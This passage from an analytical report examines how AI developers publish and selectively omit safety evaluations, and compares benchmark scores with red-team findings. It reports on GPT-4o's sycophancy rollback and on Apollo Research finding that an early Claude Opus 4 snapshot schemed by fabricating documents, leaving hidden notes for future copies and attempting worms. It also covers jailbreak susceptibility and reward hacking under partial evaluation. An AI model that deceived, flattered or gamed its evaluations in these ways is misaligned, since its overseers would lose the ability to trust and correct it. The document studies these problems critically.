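OpenAI's omission was narrower. On March 5, 2026, it released GPT-5.4 Thinking along with GPT-5.4 Pro, a more expensive version for difficult tasks. The system card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI had done the same with GPT-5.2 Pro and o3-pro. Its Pro versions appear to use the same trained model as the ordinary versions but work through several lines of reasoning in parallel and pick the best.

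OpenAI had explained in the GPT-5 system card that it did not repeat the safety tests on the Pro version because it considered the ordinary version's results "strong proxies" for the Pro version's. It did test the Pro version on biology, because parallel computation can raise scores and the model was already near a risk threshold.

The argument is reasonable for some properties. Parallel reasoning probably won't turn a model that reliably refuses harmful requests into one that complies, and a determined user could already ask the ordinary version many times and choose the best answer. But it is weaker for dangerous capabilities. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then over k attempts:

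chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts is right is 83%. A system that always recognised the right answer would therefore score 83%, and one that chose at random would score 20%. Only a test of GPT-5.4 Pro can show where it falls in that range. OpenAI may have run such tests without publishing them. According to the website 4o4-ai, the card for the later GPT-5.5 does describe how OpenAI evaluated GPT-5.5 Pro.

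Anthropic also uses one model's assessment to help judge another. It noted that Claude Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This inference is safer because the comparison model is the stronger one. Anthropic still published a full card for Opus 5.

### Results with and without safeguards

A developer can also publish only half of the evidence by testing only with safeguards or only without them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, argues that readers need both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results. It illustrates this by testing four models on questions about hazardous chemistry, then on realistic requests for help with chemical weapons based on the same questions.

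| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

A reader with only the first column of results would think GPT-4o and o1 equally dangerous. The second column alone would make o1 look much like the two less knowledgeable models, although a successful jailbreak or the theft of its weights would expose more hazardous knowledge. The exercise is limited in a way that supports its own argument, because Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards and therefore had to use questions mild enough for the finished models to answer.

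They also compared the safety results that companies had published. OpenAI reported both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results for o1. Anthropic reported only pre-mitigation results for Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google reported only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5. Alibaba published basic post-mitigation tests, Meta offered a vague statement, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation for R1.

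That comparison is now mostly of historical interest. Anthropic published both kinds of result for Claude Mythos Preview, and the Future of Life Institute lists biology and chemistry benchmarks among Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Readers cannot assume that one setting applies to a whole card, because OpenAI ran most of the Astra tests on harmful requests and jailbreaks without its outer layer of safeguards, but ran the tests for users under 18 with the protections for that group turned on.

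Tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show why it still matters which results are published. SecureBio tested the same underlying model with full production safeguards, with the separate biology classifiers off, and with no biological safeguards. With full safeguards, the model refused every request about evading biosecurity screening. Only the test without the classifiers showed that an early variant rarely refused by itself, so the classifiers accounted for nearly all the refusals. A model card with only post-mitigation results would have reported a perfect score without showing that the model depended on the classifiers.

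Safeguards can also change which model a test measures. Anthropic released one model as both Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which has some of them lifted for trusted partners. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when outsiders tested Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers screened every prompt, and the system either refused flagged prompts or sent them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A score published under Fable 5's name could therefore include answers from Opus 4.8. Such a score fairly measures what customers get, but it is a poor measure of Fable 5's own capabilities.

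### Why a result may be missing

A missing result is not evidence of a bad one unless the developer is more likely to leave out bad results than good ones. Let b be the share of all results that are bad, m the chance that the developer omits a bad result, and g the chance that it omits a good one. Then:

chance that a missing result is bad = bm/(bm + (1 − b)g)

Suppose 20% of a developer's results are bad. If the developer omits 10% of both the good and the bad results, a missing result has a 20% chance of being bad, the same as any other. If it omits half of the bad results and 10% of the good ones, the chance is 56%. Outsiders don't know these omission rates, so they have to look for signs of why a result is missing.

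| Possible cause | What would support it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Security | The developer names the test and explains the danger of running it or publishing it | Google left two tests out of an AI research benchmark because of concerns about internet access |
| Cost | The developer drops expensive tests for all similar models and keeps cheap ones | A trial with human participants for a minor update |
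| Irrelevance | The reason would apply whatever the score was | OpenAI dropped two prompt injection tests that recent models had saturated |
| Late testing | The result appears later, good or bad | SecureBio published its summary 15 days after GPT-6.2 Astra's release |
| Selective publication | Bad results go missing more often than good ones, and staff had seen them before deciding | An internal record shows a failed test that the card omits without explanation |

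Outside evaluators can also cause gaps in the published results. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, some withheld their private prompts from Fable 5 because Anthropic required users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days.

The best evidence would be a dated list of every test the developer ran, including the ones it dropped. Without that list, outsiders can run the missing tests on the released model. If the model does about as well on them as on the published tests, selective publication becomes less likely. A test left out right after a poor result deserves particular attention. For example, xAI left AgentHarm and AgentDojo out of its model cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 after Grok 4.20 had done badly on both. The timing is a reason to ask for the newer models' results, but it doesn't prove they would be poor.

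### What company scorecards reward

Scorecards put some pressure on companies to publish. The Future of Life Institute assesses test reporting by looking at which risks a company tested for, how it described its methods and whether it tested the released version. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academic researchers, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, including training data, computing resources and effects after release. A company can score better on either by describing its existing tests more fully, which helps readers but does not make the model safer.

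Companies seem to have disclosed more in response, at least for a time. The transparency index's average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, when its researchers asked companies to submit their own reports and some revealed information they had not published before. The average fell to 40 in 2025. That edition added new indicators and rated several companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek, so the fall does not mean that every company became more secretive.

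There is much less evidence that scorecards changed how companies test or release models. Nolan reports that the summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index found that OpenAI and Anthropic had become more transparent, but that no major company had a robust safety strategy. The Grok 4 case fits this pattern. xAI published a card after public criticism, but according to Hendrycks, the company had already been testing for dangerous capabilities.

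### Evaluation cards, registration and the law

An evaluation card is a standard form for reporting test results, so that an omission leaves a visible blank. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a short form that covers the languages tested, each benchmark with its metric and prompting method, safety results and outside risk assessments. Their card for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base lists 11 capability benchmarks and nothing under safety or outside assessment. Those sections may not be relevant to a base model, which is meant for other developers to build on and is not a finished chatbot, but the blanks at least let readers see that they should ask.

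Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a larger system that fills in such forms automatically from public sources. It covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the public record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers supplied none of these settings and the outsiders supplied 16.6% on average. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% limit in 94 of 181 cases. Much of this material comes from leaderboards, so the percentages do not describe system cards in particular.

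A form can still require too little detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, lets developers meet some of its criteria with a general statement about a group of tests. This saves work, but readers have to trust that the statement holds for each test in the group.

Evaluation cards also cannot reveal a test that the developer never mentions, but advance registration can. Before testing begins, the developer files a dated list of the tests it will run, the model version, the settings, the grader and any release threshold. Afterwards it publishes the result of each test or explains why there is none. Medical researchers register clinical trials for much the same purpose. A developer could still run tests privately and register only the ones it expected to pass, so a registry would work better if an outside body helped to choose the tests or could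 inspect the developer's records. For hazardous tests, the developer could file the details confidentially and publish only the outcome. The practice has barely begun in AI. Reuel and colleagues included a field for a registration link, which was empty for all 635 benchmarks in their system.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires some disclosure. Chae and colleagues note that it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which excludes most of the models people download. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish risk summaries by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified model. A large developer could therefore no longer lawfully wait six weeks after deployment to publish, as xAI did with Grok 4.

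The law still allows considerable gaps. It requires companies to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risks, so they can omit individual scores and results on bias or on conversations about self-harm. Developers may also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must generally describe the kind of material they removed and why. The law defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it, so a company could argue that a version like GPT-5.4 Pro, which uses more computation on each answer, is not a new model and needs no report of its own.

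## Comparing scores with expert red-team findings

Even when a developer publishes every result, a model's benchmark scores can conflict with expert testers' findings. A model might refuse all 1,000 harmful requests in a benchmark, while a chemist who tested it for an afternoon reports that she got it to explain how to make a nerve agent. Both results can be correct, because the benchmark estimates how often the model fails on a certain kind of request, while the chemist was looking for any request that would make it fail.

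| | Benchmark score | Expert red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Fixed items, which give a failure rate for similar requests | Requests the tester expects to work, which give no failure rate |
| Adaptation | None, since every model gets the same items | The tester changes approach after each answer |
| Severity | Usually only pass or fail | The tester can explain how much harm an answer could do |
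| Repeatability | High, for anyone with the items, settings and grader | Low, unless the tester records the exact steps |
| Cost | Low once someone has written the items | High, since skilled people need days or weeks |
| Who may publish | Anyone, if the benchmark and the model are both public | Often the developer, or testers with its permission |

Trials with human participants produce a rate, as benchmarks do, but the participants can adapt to the model's answers, as red-teamers can. These trials cost even more than red-teaming.

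### What no failures in 1,000 items can show

If a model fails each item independently with probability p, the chance that it gets through n items without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%. For 1,000 items:

(1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.003

A perfect score on 1,000 items is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million similar requests. (The upper bound is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of items.) The true rate may be much lower, but to show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million items without a failure.

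This calculation assumes that the items are a random sample of the requests the model will get. Attackers choose their requests deliberately, so the 0.3% bound does not apply to those requests. If one phrasing in a million defeats the model's safeguards, a random set of 1,000 requests has only a 0.1% chance of including it. But an attacker who finds that phrasing, or reads about it online, can use it every time, which makes the model's failure rate for that person 100%.

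Benchmark scores and red-team findings differed widely for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. In the system card, Anthropic reported that the model gave harmless responses to 98.43% of simple harmful requests in a test with tens of thousands of prompts. It also described the model as "susceptible to jailbreaks with effort", including one method that Anthropic had already published. Anthropic explained that its main commitments on catastrophic risk depended on protections outside the model, which it had not switched on for those jailbreak tests.

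A red-team finding has the opposite limitation. One reproducible failure proves that the failure exists but gives no rate. If the chemist tried 200 prompts and the last one worked, the failure rate is not 1 in 200, because she chose the prompts and learned from the first 199. How much the missing rate matters depends on the harm. A developer needs to know how often its model makes cruel jokes, but one reliable way to get nerve agent instructions may be enough to justify delaying a release. Someone should first reproduce the failure and check whether the instructions would work.

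When red-teamers find nothing, that result is also hard to interpret. If each of 12 experts independently has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^12, or 28%. In practice nobody knows each expert's chance of finding the flaw, so nobody can calculate a bound like the one for the benchmark.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because its scores were good, despite a vague warning from its own testers.

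At the time, OpenAI tested a new version with offline evaluations, which are sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what they informally called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. For the most advanced models and risky new products, it added red-teaming and tests of dangerous capabilities. Finally, it gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version.

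The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's A/B tests, the last check before launch, also measured thumbs-up ratings, so they partly measured what the training had rewarded and were unlikely to expose sycophancy.

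Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers, however, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back based on those comments alone, but decided to launch because of the positive signals from users.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, and it later described the launch as "the wrong call".

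OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and to act on testers' impressions even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and explain the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

This episode is weaker evidence for expert judgement over metrics than people sometimes claim. The testers had not named sycophancy, even though people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while. Some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. No release test measured sycophancy, so the good scores did not contradict the testers on that point. A sycophancy benchmark might have caught the problem, and some already existed. Ren and colleagues had included one in their study of safetywashing the year before.

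Odd feelings about a new model are also common. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that a review like OpenAI's produces hundreds of signals, and he points out that many programmers found Claude 3.7 strange without it causing a crisis. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious problem, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad updates and 30% of the good ones. Then:

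chance of a serious problem, given unease = (0.1 × 0.8)/(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 23%

With these invented numbers, the testers' unease more than doubles the chance of a serious problem but is still a false alarm about three times out of four. That would justify taking a few days to find out what felt wrong, though probably not cancelling the update. OpenAI doesn't mention any such follow-up in its account.

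Lambert thinks the model's sycophancy was an error in training and evaluation, made by people who are used to trusting what they can measure. Many well-respected people he knows thought that OpenAI had made the model sycophantic on purpose and reversed course only because of the backlash. OpenAI's own account fits Lambert's explanation, but outsiders cannot check how strongly the testers objected.

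### Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic received a much more specific warning that spring from Apollo Research, which it had contracted to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. The snapshot fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-propagating worms, though Apollo doubted that any of this would have worked in practice. Apollo did not think the snapshot capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but it found the rates of deception so high that it advised against deploying the model "either internally or externally".

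Anthropic published the advice in the system card with a reply. Its own staff had seen similar behaviour in the snapshot and attributed it largely, but not entirely, to a still-unfixed tendency to obey harmful system prompts. Most of Apollo's tests used prompts that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and some had obviously artificial details, such as a company called SocialMedia Co. Anthropic still called the increase in this behaviour over its previous model highly concerning.

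Anthropic then released a later version, for which it had no results on Apollo's tests. Based on similar scenarios in its own automated audit, it believed the final model behaved roughly like other deployed models. In a later risk report, Anthropic added that Apollo had not shared the full details of its tests, so Anthropic could not simply have rerun them itself. It also reported that it had made a few dozen training prompts with the same tool it used for the audit. This could have made the final model look better in the audit than it was, but Anthropic argues there were too few prompts to matter, and it saw no appreciable change in behaviour even in the areas the prompts covered.

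Apollo Research tested the released model afterwards, and its *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares that model with the snapshot across seven tasks. When Apollo gave the model a goal without urging it to pursue the goal, or gave it no goal at all, the released version schemed about half as often as the snapshot. When Apollo told it that nothing but the goal mattered, the rate did not change significantly. Even the lower rate was higher than that of any of Anthropic's Sonnet models in the comparison. The model had improved, as Anthropic said, but by less than its statement implied, and a retest before the release would have shown this.

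Apollo Research was also unsure whether its advice had been too cautious. It had not known how Anthropic trained the model or which safeguards users would encounter, and found it hard to predict real behaviour from such simple scenarios. It said it had meant a "soft recommendation" against deploying that snapshot before further investigation and safety training. By that reading, Anthropic did much of what Apollo wanted. It is unclear how much Apollo's advice contributed to this, because Anthropic had already found the problem.

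Expert findings had a more visible effect on the model's biological safeguards. Several outside red-teamers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed its threshold for help with weapons, but could not rule it out. It therefore released Opus 4 with its stricter protections as a precaution.

### The decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview

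In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public, and the benchmark results available at the time do not fully explain why. Anthropic ran 35 challenges from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, and the model solved every one in all ten attempts. A perfect score shows that the test was too easy, but not by how much. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks that involve reproducing known flaws in real software, the model scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6. That is a solid improvement but would not by itself suggest that a model was too dangerous to release.

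The model's work on real software alarmed Anthropic's staff. With very little human help, it found zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's maker) in major operating systems and web browsers. In many cases it also developed an exploit, a working way to take advantage of the flaw. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, say that the model's ability to develop exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting it. Their greatest concern was that it could combine several small footholds into a complete attack.

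Outside testers ran an early snapshot on simulated computer networks. The snapshot was the first model to complete one of their private simulations, and it carried out an attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more. But it failed in a simulation of industrial systems and found no new way to escape a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* similarly reports significant improvement on multi-step attacks and continued but less striking improvement on hacking puzzles.

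Anthropic had concluded under its Responsible Scaling Policy that catastrophic risks remained low, and the policy did not require it to restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview. It still limited access to partners that maintain important software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) announced this programme, Project Glasswing, on April 7. In his commentary *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz called it alarming that applying the policy had not revealed the danger, but he was somewhat reassured that Anthropic held the model back anyway. The case shows that hands-on findings can lead a company to be stricter than its own rules. The public was also relying on the company's judgement, because the written policy would have allowed a general release.

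Anthropic turned part of its hands-on work into a repeatable test. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser but exploited them only twice in several hundred attempts. After Mozilla fixed the flaws, Anthropic built a benchmark from 50 categories of crash and gave each model five attempts per category, in a copy of the software without some of its usual defences. Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6, but nearly all of its successes used the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those bugs and reran the test, Mythos Preview still did better. Developers could do the same with other red-team findings, using experts to discover a failure and a benchmark to measure how often it occurs.

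Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence because sceptics had accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which involve exploits, into one index. The released version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models equal, partly because they looked at results from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because many of the benchmarks were too close to saturated to show the gap that appeared on newer, harder ones.

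Epoch found less support for a leap in discovering flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Experts who used the model disagreed about its ability. Mozilla thought it was as good as elite security researchers, while the lead maintainer of curl, heavily audited data-transfer software, saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. It found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. Both assessments may be right, since earlier AI tools had already searched curl thoroughly.

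Epoch's index supports what Anthropic's staff said about exploits, the point they had stressed most. This support came only in June because the necessary benchmarks did not exist when Anthropic had to decide.

### A laboratory trial that was less alarming than the scores

Hands-on evidence can also be more reassuring than benchmarks. AI models outperform experts on many biology tests, which suggests they could teach an amateur to make a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

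The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, such as growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a modified virus. They received goals but no instructions and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. The researchers registered the design in advance, and the people who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

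The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks:

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P value (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, participants who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The AI group did no better on the main outcome, but nine successes in total are too few to show much. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI access could therefore have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At success rates as low as those observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling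 of the odds.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after they had seen the results. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The evidence points to a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely, at least for those models and users.

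*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) shows how much the setting matters. Novices answered questions and did biology tasks on a computer. Those with access to AI models beat those without on seven of eight benchmarks, and they beat experts on three of the four that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. First, specialists write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. In the trial, the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Second, the participants may not have used the models effectively. They had only four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. However, people who used the models more were not significantly more successful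 at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn from video.

A developer should not use this trial as proof that a current model is safe, because the models tested date from mid-2025 and people have become more practised at using AI since then. But the trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as setting up a laboratory and obtaining the materials, so its success rates are weak evidence of how many people could complete a whole project. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. This is a conflict of interest, though the advance registration and blind judging would have made it difficult to shape the results.

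The trial also took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time, and its results came out six months after the last session. Few developers could wait that long before a release.

Experts' opinions of Mythos Preview were also more measured than its automated scores. On virology questions with images, it scored more than twice the human experts' average. But red-teamers gave its help with biological weapons a median rating of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4. The red-teamers praised it for condensing weeks of reading into one session but said that it preferred complicated plans to simple ones and stated guesses as confidently as facts. One evaluator wrote that in one case its suggestions "would actually guarantee failure". A median of 2 still met Anthropic's benchmark of notable capability for known weapons, so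 the experts did not contradict the automated tests, but they gave reasons to think that the danger was smaller than the scores alone would suggest.

### Weaknesses of red-teaming

Red-teamers often have too little time. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. The external testers who assessed Mythos Preview's ability to do AI research were, in Anthropic's words, "severely time constrained". In external hacking tests, the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. Anthropic acknowledges that such results are lower bounds on what the model can do.

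Testers also often work with unfinished models. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 assessments of new models or groups of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Six entries say Apollo examined a snapshot or checkpoint, and only one of those describes it as a representative final version. Tests of an unfinished model can overstate or understate the risk of the released one. The early Opus 4 schemed more than the released version, while the early Mythos Preview was worse at hacking than the version partners received. Readers therefore need to know what changed after the experts finished and whether anyone repeated their most important tests.

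Developers often pay the people who test their models, and they control who gets access to the next one, so testers have a reason not to be too harsh. Still, not every paid finding is unreliable. Apollo was under contract to Anthropic when it advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4. It later declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which suggests that a paid tester can also refuse to endorse a model, though readers learn little about the model from a refusal.

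Publishing red-team findings often requires the developer's approval as well. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Apollo published its comparison of the two versions of Opus 4 with Anthropic's permission. Red-team findings can therefore be published selectively, just as benchmark scores can. Unfavourable findings are sometimes published, as when Anthropic printed Apollo's advice. Evaluators can also withhold information from developers, as Apollo did when it kept the details of its tests from Anthropic. This makes it harder for a developer to train on a test, but it also prevents the developer from repeating it.

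Results from trials with people are noisy. In Anthropic's trials with laboratory protocols, biologists averaged 6.6 critical failures with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. The difference may not mean the older model was more helpful, because each group had only ten people, and those with Opus 4.5 could spread their 16 hours of work over four days instead of three.

Finally, a summary of expert ratings can hide disagreement. Several people who tested Mythos Preview on biology thought it helped most in the areas they knew least about. One cautioned that this might be partly because people are bad at spotting errors outside their own field. Under Anthropic's rule for novel weapons, the ratings become a meaningful warning only if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, give the model a 4. This keeps the company from overreacting to one person's mistake. But if only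 one specialist on the panel knew enough to recognise a dangerous idea, the other ratings would outweigh hers. Publishing each expert's rating, field and reasons would let readers see whether that had happened.

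## Judging whether Campbell's law applies

Campbell's law describes a pressure that can corrupt a measure but doesn't always do so. Campbell called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal" and named some official statistics that seemed fairly immune. The fact that a safety score helped decide a release is therefore not enough to conclude that the score is corrupt.

### Four conditions

Corruption is most likely when four conditions hold together:

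1. The score affects something the developer values, such as a launch date, sales or its standing with regulators.
2. The developer can influence the score.
3. Gaming the score costs less than making the model safer.
4. Outsiders are unlikely to detect the gaming.

Campbell illustrated the first condition by comparing Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. The city took elaborate precautions to keep its elections honest and very few to protect the census, yet people trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had hardly used the census for anything.

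Figures that matter equally often differ on the second condition. Campbell thought the American cost-of-living index was relatively immune to distortion, and one likely reason is that the people who gain from it do not collect it. AI developers usually produce their own safety scores. They choose the model version, the settings and the grader, and sometimes which results the public sees, as with private testing on Chatbot Arena. They have much less influence when an outside body uses its own test items and runs the test on the released product.

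The third and fourth conditions belong together, because the risk of getting caught is part of the cost of gaming:

expected cost of gaming = direct cost + chance of detection × loss if detected

If a developer saves 1 unit per point by gaming a benchmark instead of doing safety work, a 10% chance of losing 10 units per point cancels the advantage. Detection without consequences doesn't reduce the advantage, because the developer loses nothing when caught.

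These conditions show how strongly a developer is tempted to game a benchmark. Finding out whether it did so still requires direct evidence, such as a model scoring much higher on old test items than on new ones.

### What a point costs

An example with invented numbers illustrates the third condition. A developer wants to raise its model's safety score by 20 points. Each point takes 2 units of effort if the team makes the model safer, but only 1 unit if it does work that helps on this test alone, such as training on close copies of the items. If the benchmark's owner hides the items and renews them regularly, the test-specific work takes 5 units per point.

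| Test items | Safety work, per point | Test-specific work, per point | Cheapest way to gain 20 points | Gain in actual safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known and fixed | 2 units | 1 unit | Test-specific work, 20 units | None |
| Hidden and renewed | 2 units | 5 units | Safety work, 40 units | 20 points |

When the benchmark items are hidden, even a developer that doesn't care about safety does the safety work. Safety work is still the better choice with public items if the developer values each point of actual safety at more than 1 unit. Two companies under the same pressure can therefore behave differently.

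In practice a team makes the easy fixes first, so each further point of real safety takes more effort than the last. Suppose the nth point takes 0.2n units of effort, so that the fifth takes 1 unit and the 20th takes 4. If the developer knows the test items, it gets five points from safety work and the other 15 from test-specific work at 1 unit each, for a total of 18 units. The score is then partly genuine, which is probably more common than an entirely fake one. If the items are hidden, all 20 points come from safety work, which takes 42 units.

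If the score takes that much effort to reach, the developer may decide it isn't worth having and switch to an easier benchmark or abandon its threshold. Hidden test items redirect effort to safety only if the developer can't abandon the test. xAI dropped its honesty threshold, which shows how easily a company can remove a limit it set for itself, whatever its reasons.

### Effort that no test rewards

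Hiding the items also does nothing for kinds of safety that the test does not cover. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled this problem in 1991 using an employee who has several tasks, some easy to measure and some hard. If the employer pays for results on the measurable tasks, the employee spends less time on the others. When the hard-to-measure tasks matter enough, the employer may do better with weak incentives or a flat salary. A safety team with a target for refusals and none for unforeseen failures has a similar incentive to neglect unforeseen failures, even if nobody can game the refusal test.

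Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI. Their "employee" is the AI model in training and their "employer" is its designer, but the arithmetic works for a safety team too. The agent divides a limited amount of effort among several qualities, giving each one a weight:

weight of a measured quality = λr + (1 − λ)w

weight of an unmeasured quality = (1 − λ)w

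Here w is how much the designer values the quality, r is how much the evaluation rewards it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's aims, drives the agent's behaviour.

Suppose a safety team has 100 hours to divide between two equally important tasks, only one of which is scored. If w and r are both 1 and λ is 0.5, the measured task has a weight of 1 and the unmeasured task has a weight of 0.5. If the quality of the work on each task is the square root of the hours spent on it, the best split is 50 hours each, but these weights lead the team to spend 80 hours on the measured task and 20 on the other.

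| | 50/50 split | 80/20 split | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured quality | 7.1 | 8.9 | +26% |
| Unmeasured quality | 7.1 | 4.5 | −37% |
| Total | 14.1 | 13.4 | −5% |

The score has risen by a quarter and the model is less safe overall, although nobody has cheated.

Wang and Huang prove that when an evaluation covers only some of the qualities that matter, effort is limited and the agent responds to the evaluation, the agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities and the overall result is worse than it could be. They compare this agent with an ideal one that fully shares the designer's aims. The proof does not show that a test is worse than no test, because a company with no safety targets might have spent ten hours on the two tasks combined.

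They also prove that the problem grows as agents get more tools. They assume that each tool adds at least one thing to check and that each pair of tools that interact adds another. If every pair interacts, ten tools need 55 checks and 100 tools need 5,050. A developer that runs five checks per tool would cover 91% of the checks needed for ten tools but only 10% of those needed for 100. Coverage falls towards zero as tools are added, unless the number of checks the developer can run grows as fast as the square of the number of tools. This result depends heavily on the assumption about pairs. It also counts every missing check equally, whereas a release decision may depend on a few severe failures that testers can cover first.

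### Gaming a fixed test and degrading the test

In everything so far, the test stays the same and the agent moves its effort towards what the test measures. Wang and Huang call this the Goodhart regime. In what they call the Campbell regime, the agent also spends effort on making its work harder to assess, so the test covers less than it used to. A coding model might, for example, write such long and intricate programs that reviewers miss most of the faults. (Campbell's own law covers both regimes, so the label is narrower than the original.)

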